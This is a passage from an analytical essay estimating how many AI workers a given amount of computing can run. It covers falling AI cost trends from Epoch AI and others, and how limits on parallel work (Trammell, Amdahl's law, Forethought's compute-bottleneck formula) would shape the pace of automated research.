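Quality and token use also tend to rise together. On *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, a score of about 88% costs under $3 for 150 answers, about 95% costs $8, and the last 3.5 points to the top score cost another $20. The top-scoring model, Gemini 4 Carbon, writes about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer as Gemini 4 Argon, at the same price per token. An agent that uses more tokens may therefore also produce more usable work. The two effects partly cancel in the count, so treating them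 as independent exaggerates the uncertainty.

### What the gap between the methods means

The evidence for the two kinds of count is largely separate. One relies on estimates of how much computation synapses and dendrites do, and the other on how many tokens GPT-5 uses to fix a program and how long programmers take to do the same. Both counts also depend on hardware terms, but if they use the same chips and utilisation, an error in those terms changes both by the same factor and doesn't affect their ratio.

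The ratio still depends on the brain's FLOP/s, the tokens per hour, the computation per token and the quality of the work. Using the ranges above:

√(16.00 + 2.32 + 0.61 + 0.64) = 4.4 orders of magnitude

Half of that, 2.2 orders of magnitude, is a factor of about 160 in either direction. GPT-5 matches a person on METR's tasks with about 46 times less computation than the 10^15 FLOP/s usually assumed for a brain. That gap is well within the expected error, so the two methods don't contradict each other. A several-thousand-fold gap would be much harder to explain by uncertain inputs.

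The work-based figure covers only tasks that AI can already do, while the brain-based one is meant to cover everything a person can do. It would therefore be a mistake to combine them with the usual statistical rule for independent measurements of one quantity, which gives more weight to the more precise ones. That rule would give the work-based figure about 82% of the weight, so the combined count would lie close to it.

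We could learn from future models which explanation of the gap is right. If an AI could do all of a person's work on 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, then 10^15 FLOP/s would be far more than a mind needs. If the tasks AI can't yet do needed much larger models or many more tokens, the work-equivalent count would fall towards the brain-based one.

### Falling costs

These counts apply to one moment, because the computation needed for a given task is falling. In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI reported in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

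They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. For each score, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, counting the tokens the model used as well as the price per token. In one of their examples, described in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on a test of doctorate-level science questions at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. That is an extreme case, since a 13-fold fall each year would give only a 47-fold fall in 18 months.

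Costs also fall more slowly the longer a level of performance has been available. On average, they fell 66% a quarter when a model first reached a level and 32% a quarter two years later, equivalent to about 75-fold and 4.7-fold over a full year. One explanation, which Emberson and Roodman did not test, is that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profits, and the energy needed for the work falls more slowly than the price.

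Other measurements give somewhat different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and attributed this to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Epoch AI had earlier found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

The fall in cost comes mainly from new models replacing old ones. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) compared the prices of 203 models in July and August 2026 and found a median change of zero, so someone who kept using the same model would typically have saved nothing. *Razavi-Bench* found that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen sharply, but the cost of a fully correct answer to the same question had risen, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell.

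### Software gains and chip gains

Better chips explain only a small part of the 13-fold fall. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016. Over nine years, that is a gain of about 1.5-fold a year, close to the historical rate for computing that Emberson and Roodman use as a comparison. Removing it leaves

13 ÷ 1.5 = about 8.7-fold a year

for better software, smaller models and lower profit margins. Nobody has separated these precisely, so 8.7 is probably too high for software alone.

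The number of minds a gigawatt can run is limited by performance per watt, not performance per dollar. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of AI supercomputers rose 34% a year at a fixed precision. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows much faster, at 3.4-fold a year, but part of that growth comes from installing more chips, which need more power.

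The next table converts these rates into the time needed to make up for a higher estimate of the computation per mind.

| Trend | Gain per year | Years for a factor of 10 | Years for a factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a given performance, Epoch AI | 13× | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| The same, without chip gains | 8.7× | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| *The Price of Progress*, lower rate | 5× | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, two years after a level is first reached | 4.7× | 1.5 | 6.0 |
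| Chip energy efficiency, Pilz and colleagues | 1.34× | 7.9 | 31 |

At the 13-fold annual rate of progress, a tenfold increase in the compute each mind needs therefore delays reaching a given count by about 11 months. If a mind needed 10^17 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, it would take a little under two years longer before a gigawatt could run the same number of minds. With chip improvements alone, the delay would be almost 16 years.

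The shorter delay depends on software improving as quickly for whole minds as it has for benchmark questions. Better software can reduce the computation a machine needs to match the brain's abilities. So far, researchers have measured such savings only for abilities that AI already has, and some of those savings may come from training models specifically for the tests. There is no starting price for an AI that can do everything a person can. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* makes the related point that a falling price doesn't show that producing intelligence has become cheaper at the same rate. A 13-fold annual gain also can't continue for long before reaching the minimum computation the task requires, although nobody knows what that minimum is.

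### Runtime compute in growth models

Economists convert a stock of chips into a supply of labour using the computation needed to run an AI worker, often called runtime compute. In the GATE model, this requirement can vary by task, and its average can understate how much that variation matters.

If half the hours in a job go to tasks that need 10^15 FLOP/s and the other half to tasks that need 10^17, the average is about 5 × 10^16. At 30% utilisation, a gigawatt of H100s could run about 3,000 workers doing this job, compared with 150,000 if every task needed 10^15. The harder half uses 99% of the computation, so reducing the computation needed for the easier half would barely change the number of workers.

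Some tasks may be impossible for AI, however many AI workers the available chips could run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency, the output that a unit of computing produces on a task AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Dividing computing power by runtime compute captures only efficiency. In the paper's model, the share of tasks AI can do never reaches 100%, so some research always needs people.

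How much an error in the count matters depends on the work. OpenAI's estimated 7 million digital workers equal about 0.2% of the world's 3.6 billion workers, and Epoch AI considers that too few to drive explosive growth even if AI could fully substitute for people. Work such as answering customers' questions divides easily, so ten times as many workers could serve about ten times as many customers. But the leading AI companies have around 10,000 employees, so 7 million AI researchers would outnumber them 700 to 1, and even the 116,000 or so in the brain-based count would do so by about 12 to 1.

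### Limits on parallel work

Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) contrasts research with manufacturing. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that write the same paper discover almost nothing more than one team would. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

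Standard growth models allow for some duplicated work, but still assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion. Trammell thinks this can't hold for very large numbers. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He proposes that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the "parallelization technology" needed to organise it. If current methods could coordinate only 10,000 researchers on a problem, a gigawatt that ran 10 million would solve it no faster than one that ran 100,000.

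Older results about computers and software teams point the same way. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) draws on Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that must happen in sequence limits the gain from doing the rest in parallel:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (sequential share + parallel share ÷ number of workers)

If 5% of a project must happen in sequence, no number of workers can finish it more than 20 times as fast. The burden of communication also grows with the square of a team's size, according to Brooks's law. Ten people form 45 pairs, while a million agents form about 500 billion. The outlook is better if extra workers take on larger problems instead of finishing the same one sooner, as in Gustafson's law.

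Research also needs computers for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a formula from economics in which researchers and computing can only partly replace each other. If both have equal weight and computing stays fixed, one version is

pace of progress = (½ × researchers^−0.2 + ½)^−5

where the number of researchers and the pace of progress both equal 1 today. An unlimited number of researchers would raise the pace 32-fold, in line with Forethought's figure of about 30. The table compares this formula with Amdahl's law.

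| Researchers, relative to today | Speed-up if 5% of the work is sequential | Speed-up if computing is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 15 |
| 1 million | 20 | 24 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 32 |

Under the fixed-computing formula, 700 times as many researchers would make progress about 10 times as fast, and 12 times as many about 3 times as fast. So a 60-fold disagreement about the number of researchers becomes a roughly threefold disagreement about the pace of research. This result depends on the formula's exponent, which is uncertain.

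Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues for expecting a large effect anyway. Soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Software progress could then be especially fast because it doesn't require new factories.

Trammell also expects automated research to speed up progress greatly, and thinks it will probably still cause a technological explosion. That depends on how quickly the ability to coordinate researchers improves. If this ability grows as fast as the number of researchers, the standard forecasts hold. If it grows more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion happens later. If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

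Replacing human researchers with AI may bring a large one-time improvement in coordination, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training. But copies also share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did. This weakens the case for the highest counts, because minds that share one set of weights need the least memory but are also the most likely to duplicate one another's work.

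Faster minds have an advantage over extra copies when each step depends on the one before. But they would still have to wait for training runs and other experiments, where many of the steps must also happen in order.

Researchers have barely studied how many AI agents can usefully work on one problem. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. That would show how many agents can work on the task before extra ones start duplicating work, and how much that number could rise with better coordination tools.
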